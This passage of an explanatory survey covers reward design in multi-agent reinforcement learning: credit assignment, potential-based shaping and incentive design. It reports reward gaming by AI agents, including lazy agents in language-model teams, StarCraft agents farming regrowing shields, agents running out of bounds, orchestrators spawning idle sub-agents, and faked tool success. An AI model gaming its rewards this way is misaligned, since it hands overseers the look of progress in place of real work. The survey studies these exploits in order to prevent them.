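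Separate bonuses gave the best results, a shared learned bonus did slightly worse, and the team's reward alone did far worse. This ranking held even when Liu and colleagues gave every arrangement the same computing time per decision, so learning the bonus left less time for planning. With separate bonuses, one agent usually ended up with a positive bonus, which helped it find the food, while the other's stayed close to zero, which helped it remain at the shelter. Runs in which the bonuses did not separate this way scored worse.

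The result depends on the task and on the agents' limitations. In a second grid world, where two agents had to trap a prey in a corner, the shared learned bonus did better than separate ones. That task had no obvious division of labour. In the food task, agents that planned furthest ahead specialised just as well with the team's reward alone. The individual bonuses seem to have made up for limited planning, so a designer with more capable agents might not need them. The study used only two agents, and both already had a perfect model of the environment.

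### Lazy agents in language-model teams

In a team of language models, an agent's actions are pieces of text, and the team's reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most methods for training such teams reward the system as a whole, so the reward doesn't show which agent helped. An agent can therefore free-ride, contributing nothing and earning as much as one that solves the problem.

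In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a two-agent system for solving mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors progress, and the other carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns and use the same underlying model with different instructions. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or copied what the planner had written, leaving the planner to solve the problem alone.

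To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues hid one agent's message from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change meant the hidden message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

This is surprising because the agents act in sequence and a useless message makes the next agent's job harder. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula. ReMA uses a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns to keep long conversations from dominating.

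Suppose a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt reach the same correct answer. The formula divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt, so a turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Zhang and colleagues prove that training strengthens the short attempt more unless the long attempt's contribution at that turn is at least twice as large before the division. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the formula favoured them.

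The paper's further claim that short attempts also have an advantage when the answer is wrong, because training penalises them less, does not follow from its theorem. A larger update after a wrong answer pushes the model further away from that attempt, so the formula should penalise short failures more. The explanation is therefore convincing only for attempts that succeed.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

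- It removes the division by the number of turns.
- It adds a reward for influence. For each message, the method compares how likely the next message is with and without it, then averages the result over similar messages from other attempts.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent earns a reward if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or an incorrect one less likely, and a penalty in the opposite cases.

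Zhang and colleagues describe the influence measure as "Shapley-inspired". Computing exact Shapley values would require the model to write many alternative continuations of each conversation, which would take too much computation during training. The measure averages over different wordings of an idea rather than over subsets of agents, so it is not a Shapley value. It also rewards influence whether or not it is useful. A confident mistake can strongly affect the next message, and the reward for a correct final answer has to counteract this.

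The table shows the average score on seven mathematics tests, in per cent, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With lazy agents, the two-agent system did worse than a single agent. The remedy raised its average score above the single agent's, although the single agent stayed slightly ahead on two of the seven tests at the larger size. ReMA's training also collapsed after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's remained stable.

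Each part of the remedy seems to contribute. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the smaller model scored 52.3 with all three parts. It scored 47.9 when Zhang and colleagues restored the division by turns, 45.3 without the influence reward and 50.6 without restarts. Simply instructing the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score on a 500-question test only slightly, from 74.4 to 75.6.

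A reward can also credit the wrong part of a single agent's output. In MAESTRO, several agents propose solutions, and a central agent chooses one and explains why. If the reward applies to the whole text, training may strengthen a long-winded explanation just because the choice was right. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the reward for a correct choice only to the words that state the choice, and train the explanation separately by ranking it against the alternatives. Compared with rewarding the whole text, this raised accuracy from 61.3% to 62.9% on one mathematics test and from 26.3% to 28.5% on a harder one.

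### Eight kinds of reward and their exploits

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works and sorts the rewards for language-model teams into eight families, each with its typical exploits or failures.

| Family | What earns reward | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team | The team's final result | Free-riding |
| Individual | Each agent's own result | Agents favour subtasks they can already solve; lazy agents |
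| Role-specific | Performance in a role, such as planning | Standards for different roles don't fit together |
| Process | Separate steps of the work | Unnecessary steps; steps written to please the scoring model |
| Tool use | Successful use of tools | Needless calls; faked success |
| Debate or verifier | Messages or arguments that a judge approves | Overlong messages; agents and judge drift together |
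| Orchestration | How well a lead agent divides and coordinates the work | Starting helpers that do nothing useful |
| Hybrid | A weighted mixture of the others | One part drowns out the rest; the balance drifts |

Some of these exploits have partial remedies. To discourage needless tool calls, a designer can reward a call only if it contributes to a correct result. If the judge is a language model from the same family as the agents, its scores can become uninformative as the judge and agents drift together, and Zhang found few methods that prevent this. One trains the judge against a program that checks formal proofs, so its standard doesn't depend on another model. Orchestration rewards, such as the one Moonshot AI used for its Kimi model, have no close counterpart in single-agent training because they concern which other agents should exist.

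The larger systems in the survey mostly use hybrids, and in every case the designers set the weights by hand. Counterfactual credit is still rare, and only one of the 84 works estimates what would have happened without a particular message. Most academic methods train on episodes of no more than about 100 decisions, while episodes in some industrial systems reportedly involve thousands. When the only reward comes at the end, the effect of any one decision is harder to detect in a longer episode, so these methods may work less well in practice.

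Process, tool and judge rewards arrive more often during an episode than a single final reward. This gives agents more to learn from, but Zhang warns that it also gives them more to exploit. An agent rewarded for its final answer, its steps, its tool calls and its judge's approval can raise its score in four ways, and only the reward for the final answer depends directly on whether the answer is correct.

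Zhang offers this warning as a hypothesis. In the survey, methods with many extra rewards tend to have smaller reported improvements than methods with few, as would happen if agents were exploiting the extra rewards. But the improvements are relative to different baselines, so the comparison is weak. The lazy-agent study suggests the opposite, since its two extra rewards improved the results and removing either one made them worse. Its tests scored final answers, so neither extra reward could raise the scores unless the agents got better at mathematics. A designer can run the same check by removing each extra reward in turn and comparing the teams on a held-out measure.

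## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Even when a designer has divided a team's reward well, the agents may learn nothing if they almost never earn it. Suppose a task requires twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. The rest all give zero reward, so the agent can't tell a promising start from a hopeless one. Designers therefore add a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate progress.

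*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how intermediate rewards went wrong in NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Learning agents succeed so rarely that rewarding only success gives them nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters repeatedly.

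Bonuses for exploring can fail in the same way. A programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for every screen that looked new. The agent left its first room and then stopped in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. In both games, the agent found a bonus it could collect repeatedly without getting closer to the goal.

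### Shields that grow back

A team of agents found a similar bonus in the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned the game into 22 small battles. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the game's own program controls the enemy. The goal is to win as many battles as possible.

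A designer can give the team only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An untrained team that loses every battle would then get −1 each time, however well it fought. The default reward therefore also depends on the damage the agents deal and receive and on the units each side loses.

Some enemy units are Protoss, a race whose units have a shield as well as health. Attackers have to remove the shield before they can reduce the unit's health, and the shield grows back if it isn't damaged for a while. The reward counted a loss of either shield or health as damage.

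In an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan explains that when the agents could have destroyed a Protoss unit, they learned to let its shield recover and then attack it again, repeating the cycle. Each new attack earned more reward but brought them no closer to defeating the enemy. This required some coordination, because a single agent that kept firing would have stopped the shield from recovering.

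Samvelyan gives no scores and doesn't name the battles, so it isn't clear how much the agents gained or how often they went on to win. Dharna and colleagues say that the designers patched the exploit but don't explain how.

The damage bonus may also have held agents back even when they didn't exploit it. In one battle, six units face 24 enemies and need to retreat to a narrow passage before they fight. Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams with three learning methods, and in most runs the agents learned only to damage enemies from where they stood. The best method had a median win rate of zero over 12 runs, although one run reached 75%. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the failures to the methods' lack of directed exploration, but the bonus also let the agents earn reward without moving.

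Removing the bonus would not have stopped agents from exploiting the game, because agents trained without it learned to run out of bounds so that the game's own program took over the fighting.

### A bonus that cancels out

The damage bonus failed because it paid for progress and took nothing back when the progress was lost. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed a kind of bonus that does both. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, usually higher for states that look closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

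F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, the bonus is simply the change in potential.

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Each bonus counts towards the return with the usual discount, so the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets. A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

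γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The total depends on where the episode started, where it ended and how long it took, but not on the route. If an agent leaves a state and returns to it after k steps, the loop adds (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s). Without discounting, this is zero. With discounting, the loop lowers the total if the potential is positive and raises it if the potential is negative. Even then, the agent can't build up an unlimited bonus by repeating the loop, because n loops add (γⁿᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which never exceeds |Φ(s)|.

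The term γᵀΦ(s_T) can still create a bad incentive because the agent influences how the episode ends. If a failed episode can end in a state with a high potential, the agent has a reason to fail that way. The designer therefore sets the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends, including when a time limit ends it. Giving all these states the same positive potential isn't enough when γ is below 1, because the agent would then gain by finishing early.

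If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the total bonus in each episode is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If episodes never end, the same result holds as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks the last term towards zero.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A different bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to establish that from the environment's details.

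The bonus has to use the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose γ is 0.95 and an agent goes from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back. With the correct formula, it receives 9.5 and then −10, which is worth −9.5 after discounting, so the loop adds nothing. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus, the agent receives 10 and then −10, and the loop is worth 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used a discount factor of 1 in the bonus and mostly 0.95 in the learning algorithm, and reported that the mismatch had a negligible effect in practice. It lost the guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but its deep-learning agents weren't guaranteed to find that policy anyway.

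### Why it still speeds up learning

A bonus with the same total in every episode can still help an agent learn, because the agent receives it along the way, long before the final reward.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) explains this with a result by Wiewiora about Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get by taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives the potential-based bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with estimates higher by Φ(s).

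If both agents have the same experience, they correct their estimates by the same amount. The bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first agent's correction. The second agent's estimate for the next state is higher by γΦ(s′) after discounting, and its current estimate is higher by Φ(s), so its correction contains the same two terms. The two agents' estimates in any state therefore differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action. Agents that choose actions based only on the differences between the actions' estimates will behave identically.

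The potential is a first guess at how good each state is. If the guess were perfect, the best action in each state would have a shaped value of zero, and every worse action would have a negative value. A poor guess can lead the agent to choose worse actions for a long time, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

### The shield bonus with a potential

In an invented example, an enemy unit has 80 points of shield and 100 of health, winning the battle is worth 50, and there is no discounting. Under the damage bonus, the team earns 1 for every point it removes. The alternative uses a potential equal to the number of points the enemy is currently missing, which starts at zero and falls when the shield grows back.

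| Event | Damage bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Agents remove the shield | +80 | +80 |
| Shield grows back | 0 | −80 |
| One complete cycle | +80 | 0 |
| Ten cycles | +800 | 0 |

Under the damage bonus, a quick win earns 180 for damage and 50 for winning, or 230 in total. Three shield cycles earn 240 without a win. Repeating the cycle ten times and then destroying the enemy earns 800 + 230 = 1,030. The team's win rate would look perfect, so the designer would also have to check how long the battles last to notice the problem.

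Under the potential-based bonus, a win earns 50 in total and a defeat earns 0. The potential must return to zero when the battle ends, so a team that strikes the final blow with the enemy missing 170 points has 170 deducted from its reward at that step. This doesn't discourage winning, because a defeat at that point would bring the same deduction. Postponing the deduction doesn't help either, since with discounting the team loses 170(1 − γ) at every step it keeps a potential of 170.

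A simpler fix would be to reward each point of damage only the first time the agents inflict it. This limits the bonus but can still change the goal. Suppose a cautious plan always removes 170 points and never wins, while a bold plan wins 60% of the time and otherwise does no damage. The cautious plan earns 170, and the bold one earns 0.6 × 230 = 138 on average. A team trained on this reward would therefore learn the cautious plan and never win. With the potential-based bonus, the cautious plan earns 0 and the bold one earns 30 on average, so the bold plan is better.

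The designer can use this potential even if no agent sees the whole battlefield. The StarCraft environment provides the full state during training, including the health and shield of every unit, and the agents need only the reward computed from this state.

### Several learners and the same equilibria

Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn together. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, the bonus changes an agent's return by −Φ(s₀), whichever policy it follows. Its best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria. This holds even if the agents have different potentials or some have none.

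*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse for games. If a bonus that depends on the change of state does not have this form, there may be a game in which it creates an equilibrium that the original game doesn't have.

The theorem also means that shaping can't solve the harvest game. In a single round, both agents begin in the same state and the game ends after one action, so each agent's bonus is −Φ(s₀) whether it restrains itself or grabs. Mutual grabbing therefore remains the only equilibrium. The designer could instead change the game by adding 3 to an agent's reward whenever it restrains itself. Against a restrained co-player, restraint would then earn 6 and grabbing 5. Against a grabbing one, restraint would earn 3 and grabbing 1, so both agents would restrain themselves.

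In games with several equilibria, shaping can affect which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko explain that this happens because the bonus changes what an agent explores and therefore what all the agents experience. In the earlier example, two agents can either lift a heavy crate together or fetch small boxes alone. If the potential rises as they approach the crate, they will often be there at the same time and may discover that they can lift it. If it rises as they approach the boxes instead, they may learn to fetch boxes and never try the crate. Both outcomes are equilibria of the original game, so both are consistent with the theorem.

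This makes the guarantee much weaker than for one agent. A single agent's optimal policies all have the same return, so it doesn't matter which one the agent learns. But equilibria can differ greatly in value, as in the earlier game where two learners settled for 4 each when they could have earned 10. A designer can therefore use potential-based shaping correctly and still end up with a team that performs worse than before.

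The evidence on shaping is mixed. Earlier studies that Devlin and Kudenko review found that it made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium, but this depends on a well-chosen potential. *SAT-MARL* warns that performance can get better or worse. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* found that bonuses can shorten learning in KeepAway, a simplified football game in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. It tested three sets of bonuses, which encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles. A designer should therefore train the team several times with and without the bonus and compare the final policies on a held-out measure. A faster rise in reward isn't enough to show that the bonus helped, because the agents may only be reaching a poor equilibrium sooner.

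### Potentials that change during training

The designer may not know a good potential in advance and may want to improve it as the agents learn. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the method to potentials that change during learning. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where the agent was in state s at time t and in state s′ at time t′.

The sum still telescopes as long as the designer uses the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. If the potential of a state was 6 on arrival and an update raises it to 8, the next bonus must still subtract 6. Subtracting 8 would leave a difference of 2 that doesn't cancel, and such differences could favour some policies over others.

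This is useful when another program estimates progress. *MARS-RA* (2026) estimates how much members of a team of embodied agents, such as robots, contribute to a shared task. Because the estimates change during training, it uses them to define a changing potential instead of adding them directly to the reward. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a potential from images and relies on the same argument about equilibria. In both cases, scoring errors don't change the equilibria, but they can affect which one the agents reach.

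### Temporary bonuses in Kimi K2.5

Some forms of progress are hard to express as a potential. Designers can instead give an ordinary bonus early in training and gradually withdraw it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes one such method, PIES, which lowers the weight of the shaping reward to zero.

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, used temporary bonuses to train a language model to direct a team. The company Moonshot AI developed the model. One copy of it, the orchestrator, divides a task into parts and starts sub-agents that work on them at the same time. Its reward belongs to the orchestration family, one of the eight kinds that Zhang distinguishes, and has three terms:

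r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system completes the whole task. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish depends on the share of assigned subtasks the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale these two bonuses.

The Kimi Team added r_parallel to prevent what they call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything with a single agent. On its own, this bonus led to spurious parallelism, an exploit in which the orchestrator started many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The r_finish reward is meant to prevent this.

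To illustrate each bonus's effect with invented numbers, suppose that starting sub-agents earns 0.3 and completing subtasks earns up to 0.3 more.

| What the orchestrator does | Task reward only | With the starting bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task badly | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Starts idle sub-agents and works alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
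| Gives sub-agents trivial errands and works alone | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Divides the task well | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.40 |

An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to divide tasks well earns more by working alone, so with only the task reward it may stop trying to divide them. The starting bonus makes even a bad division earn more than working alone, but leaving sub-agents idle earns still more. Adding the completion bonus makes a bad division earn more than leaving sub-agents idle, but giving them trivial errands then earns more than a bad division.

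These bonuses are not potential-based, because the orchestrator keeps what it earned for starting a sub-agent even if the sub-agent achieves nothing. The Kimi Team therefore gradually reduce (anneal) both weights to zero during training. By the end, only the task reward remains, so starting a sub-agent that contributes nothing earns no more than working alone. But an orchestrator that has already learned to start such sub-agents could continue to do so when this doesn't lower the task reward.

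The Kimi Team also discourage useless sub-agents by limiting the number of critical steps. They count these by adding the orchestrator's own steps at each stage to those of the slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 20 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 21 critical steps. Splitting the 20-step job evenly between two sub-agents reduces the count to 13, but adding idle sub-agents doesn't reduce it.

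During this training, the sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their output as part of its environment. The Kimi Team froze them because whether an answer is correct doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. Freezing them also leaves only one learner, which avoids the problem of several agents adapting to one another. However, it also prevents the sub-agents from learning to work better with the orchestrator.

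The reported results favour the swarm, as the team calls this arrangement. On WideSearch, which tests gathering many pieces of information, the swarm scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.7%. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. The single agent's score rose to 74.9% when it could discard old material as its working text filled up, so better memory management closed most of the gap on that test. Kimi says in its launch announcement that the swarm needed between 3 and 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach a given level of performance in wide searches. This is a saving in time, but the swarm may have done much more work in total, because only the slowest sub-agent counts towards critical steps.

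These comparisons measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the bonuses contributed. Measuring that would require ablations, training runs that each leave out one part of the design. Without the starting bonus, the orchestrator might still have learned to divide tasks, because the limit on critical steps also encouraged this and the team chose training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time. A separate run with constant bonuses would show whether annealing made a difference.

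The timing of the annealing also matters. The Kimi Team reports that accuracy and the number of sub-agents working at once both rose during training. If the number of sub-agents kept rising after the bonuses had gone, the orchestrator was probably dividing tasks because doing so helped. The bonuses may have caused the increase if it happened only while they lasted. We can't tell which happened from the reward formula without knowing the values of λ₁ and λ₂ over time.

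Weights & Biases' *Action Guidance* gives a schedule that others could repeat. The method trains a main agent on the rare final reward while auxiliary agents, trained on shaped rewards, guide its actions. In the example settings, guidance stays at 95% for 800,000 steps, then decreases steadily over another million. Other teams can use such a schedule to check whether the agents' behaviour changes when guidance starts to fall, and whether a shorter period of guidance would have been enough.

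## Taxing and paying self-interested agents

Suppose the two agents in the harvest game belong to different owners who each care only about their own agent's harvest. Potential-based shaping leaves mutual grabbing as the only equilibrium, so a designer who wants restraint has to change what the agents earn. An incentive function is a rule that adds payments or penalties to agents' rewards according to what they do. Tolls, fines, subsidies and income taxes are examples. Agents can also pay one another, but here a central designer sets the payments. The agents still pursue their own rewards, so the designer has to work out how they will respond to the rule and to each other.

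### A tax on grabbing

Let the designer charge an agent t each time it grabs. The payoffs become:

| | Co-player restrains | Co-player grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − t |
| Grab | 5 − t, 0 | 1 − t, 1 − t |

If the co-player restrains itself, an agent gets 3 for restraint and 5 − t for grabbing, so restraint is better when the tax t is above 2. If the co-player grabs, the agent gets 0 for restraint and 1 − t for grabbing, so a tax above 1 is enough. A tax above 2 therefore makes restraint better whatever the co-player does, and both agents restrain themselves. With a tax below 1, both still grab.

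Between 1 and 2, an agent does better by grabbing if its co-player restrains itself and by restraining itself if its co-player grabs. In the pure-strategy equilibria (those without randomising), one agent therefore grabs and the other restrains itself.

| Tax | Pure equilibrium | Rewards after tax | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both grab | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | One grabs | 3.5, 0 | 5 |
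| 2.5 | Both restrain | 3, 3 | 6 |

A tax of 1.5 raises the total harvest from 2 to 5, but one agent now takes everything. The tax created this pattern, which nobody intended. The total also falls short of the pass mark of 5.5 suggested earlier. In another equilibrium, each agent restrains itself with probability t − 1, where t is the tax. At a tax of 1.5, each agent restrains itself half the time, and the total harvest averages 4.5.

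A payment for restraint affects the agents' choices in the same way as an equal tax on grabbing, because only the difference in reward between the two actions matters. But paying each agent 2.5 for restraint costs the designer 5 per round. With a tax of 2.5, the designer pays nothing and collects nothing, because nobody grabs, and both agents earn 3 instead of the 1 they would earn without the tax. However, the designer must be able to detect grabbing and collect the tax. If it detects only half the grabs, the expected charge is halved, so the tax has to exceed 4.

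The designer could instead charge each agent for the harm it does. Grabbing lowers a restrained co-player's reward by 3, from 3 to 0, and a grabbing co-player's reward by 4, from 5 to 1. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax. Under this tax, grabbing leaves an agent 1 worse off than restraint if its co-player restrains itself, and 3 worse off if its co-player grabs. The difference reward produced the same two losses when both agents had one owner.

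Garrido-Merchán applies a Pigouvian tax to a choice between two roads. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so without a toll everyone takes it and spends an hour travelling. If half the drivers used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. A toll equivalent to x hours produces this even split, because the second road's travel time and toll then add up to 2x hours, which equals the first road's one hour when x is one half.

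However, each driver still gives up the equivalent of an hour. Those on the second road spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes. The whole benefit goes to the designer as toll revenue, so the drivers gain only if the designer returns it to them.

### Choosing an incentive and waiting for the response

Two inequalities are enough to set the harvest tax. In a larger game, the designer faces a two-level problem:

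1. Choose the parameters η of an incentive function, such as the tax rate for each income bracket.
2. Let the agents adapt to the new rewards until they reach an equilibrium π*.
3. Score the resulting behaviour, subtract the cost of the payments, and use the result to choose better parameters.

The designer looks for the incentives η that maximise J(π*) − λC(η, π*), where π* is an equilibrium of the game under η. J measures the designer's success, C is the net amount paid to the agents, and λ is the weight given to that cost. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a rule that links payments to actions and the followers then choose their best responses.

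Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* that problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so nobody expects to find an efficient method that solves them all. Step 2 alone is hard, even with two agents and one fixed incentive.

The score can also jump when the tax changes slightly. In the harvest game, raising the tax from 0.5 to 0.9 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the total harvest from 2 to 5. From most starting points, a designer who made small changes to the tax and watched the final result would not learn whether to raise or lower it.

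### Mechanism design and honest reports

Economists study a closely related problem called mechanism design. A mechanism has a rule for choosing an outcome and a rule for payments. The designer chooses both so that self-interested participants bring about a desired result. In the standard version, each participant knows something the designer doesn't, such as how much it values an item, and may lie about it. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no participant can gain by lying.

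Suppose the designer sells the sole right to harvest a patch to the highest bidder. If the winner pays its own bid, an agent that values the right at 10 has a reason to bid less. In a second-price auction, the winner instead pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán works through cases where the highest competing bid is 7. An agent that values the right at 10 gains 3 whether it bids 10 or 12, but loses the auction if it bids 5. An agent that values the right at 5 would win by bidding 8, but at a loss of 2. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't do better than bid its true value.

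The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea to more complicated choices. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which its presence reduces the value available to the others. In the auction, the other bidder would have won an item it values at 7 if the winner had been absent, so the winner pays 7. As Garrido-Merchán notes, this payment gives each participant a kind of difference reward, with absence as the default. To calculate the payment, the mechanism chooses a new outcome for the others without the participant, whereas the difference reward described earlier held their actions fixed.

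The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms in which participants report truthfully. Any outcome that participants reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism can also be reached by a truthful one. The truthful mechanism carries out whatever strategy each participant would have used in the original, so participants have no reason to lie.

Garrido-Merchán treats reward hacking as a failure of incentive compatibility. The comparison is helpful, but incentive compatibility covers only the reports and actions that the designer has modelled. A second-price auction is truthful in theory even if a bidder can alter the software that records the bids.

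Yang and colleagues set incentive compatibility aside. They argue that in many simulations everyone knows the payoffs, so agents have no private information to report, and that an agent's preferences are just its reward function, which changes whenever the designer changes the incentive. They also use simulations to study how behaviour develops, without expecting it to settle at an equilibrium. These reasons are good when the designer trains all the agents, but weaker when the agents belong to separate companies, because each company knows what its agent is trying to achieve and may profit from hiding it.

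### Searching over simulated equilibria

The most direct way to solve the two-level problem is to try an incentive, train the agents to equilibrium in a simulator, record the score and try another. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Jennings and colleagues, 2019) does this with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the past scores and uses it to predict which untried incentive offers the largest expected improvement. The method needs only the score of each trial, so the designer doesn't have to know how the score depends on the incentive.

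Mguni and colleagues restrict the method to Markov potential games. These games have a single function of the joint policy, called the potential, and when one agent alone switches policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. (This potential is unrelated to the one used in reward shaping.) Agents that keep improving their own returns therefore also keep increasing the potential, so they can't cycle back to earlier joint policies. Many congestion and resource-sharing games have this structure.

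Their first experiment uses a small road network called Braess's example. Without tolls, all the agents send their traffic along the same middle road. The search found a toll on that road that spread the traffic evenly. The second network represents part of London, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. Travel time on each road is a fixed amount plus a delay that rises more and more steeply as traffic increases. After 150 trials, the search had converged on tolls for three roads. The designer's score measured only how evenly traffic spread over a chosen set of roads, but the drivers' total return also rose substantially.

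In another experiment, 2,000 agents choose where to stand in a two-dimensional area, much as freelance taxi drivers choose where to wait. They prefer certain places but dislike crowds. The designer wants them spread in a particular pattern, such as one that matches where customers are. With the added payments, the agents came very close to the target pattern within about 200 trials. The payments also worked when the target changed over three time steps, with a search of about 400 trials.

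The convergence argument assumes that equilibria change continuously with the incentive. This assumption is doubtful, because the harvest game is also a potential game at any tax, yet its pure equilibria change abruptly at taxes of 1 and 2. Bayesian optimisation can still find a good tax when the score has jumps, but a designer shouldn't treat the theorem as a guarantee that it will.

The main practical drawback is that every trial requires a complete training run. The runs shown in the London comparison last 6,000 learning iterations. At that length, 150 trials take 900,000 iterations for a network of 13 roads.

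### Following the agents' learning

MetaGrad, a method from Yang and colleagues, adjusts the incentive after every learning update by the agents instead of waiting for an equilibrium. It calculates how a small change to the incentive would have changed each agent's update, and how the altered update would have changed the designer's score in the next batch of experience. Multiplying these two effects and summing over the agents gives a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the incentive.

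A single step in the harvest game shows how this works. Each agent restrains itself with probability 0.5, then changes that probability by 0.1 times the difference between its average earnings from restraint and from grabbing. With a tax of 0.5, restraint earns 1.5 on average and grabbing 2.5, so the probability drops to 0.4. With a tax of 0.6, grabbing earns 2.4 and the probability drops only to 0.41. The expected harvest after the update is 4.08 with the lower tax and 4.12 with the higher one, so the designer raises the tax.

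If either tax stayed in place, the agents would eventually grab every time, so the two equilibria would be the same. MetaGrad can detect an improvement because it uses the direction in which the agents' strategies are changing rather than the equilibrium they eventually reach.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaGrad with a designer that is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which they call dual-RL. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, one of their tests, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if two others pull a lever, and those two lose 1 each. The designer can pay each agent up to 2. A payment slightly above 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile, so in the best outcome the designer pays two agents to pull it and the other three leave. The three earn 30, the two lose 2, and the designer pays out about 2, which leaves a total of about 26.

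MetaGrad reached 26, and it also reached the optimum of about 40 in a ten-agent version. Dual-RL failed in seven of its eight runs, and the one success used the same random seed that Yang and colleagues had used to tune its settings.

The failure occurs because payments take time to change behavior. An agent paid for pulling the lever changes what it does only after it has learned from the payment, usually over many episodes. A designer that learns from each episode's score therefore counts the cost of a payment but not its benefit, which comes in later episodes.

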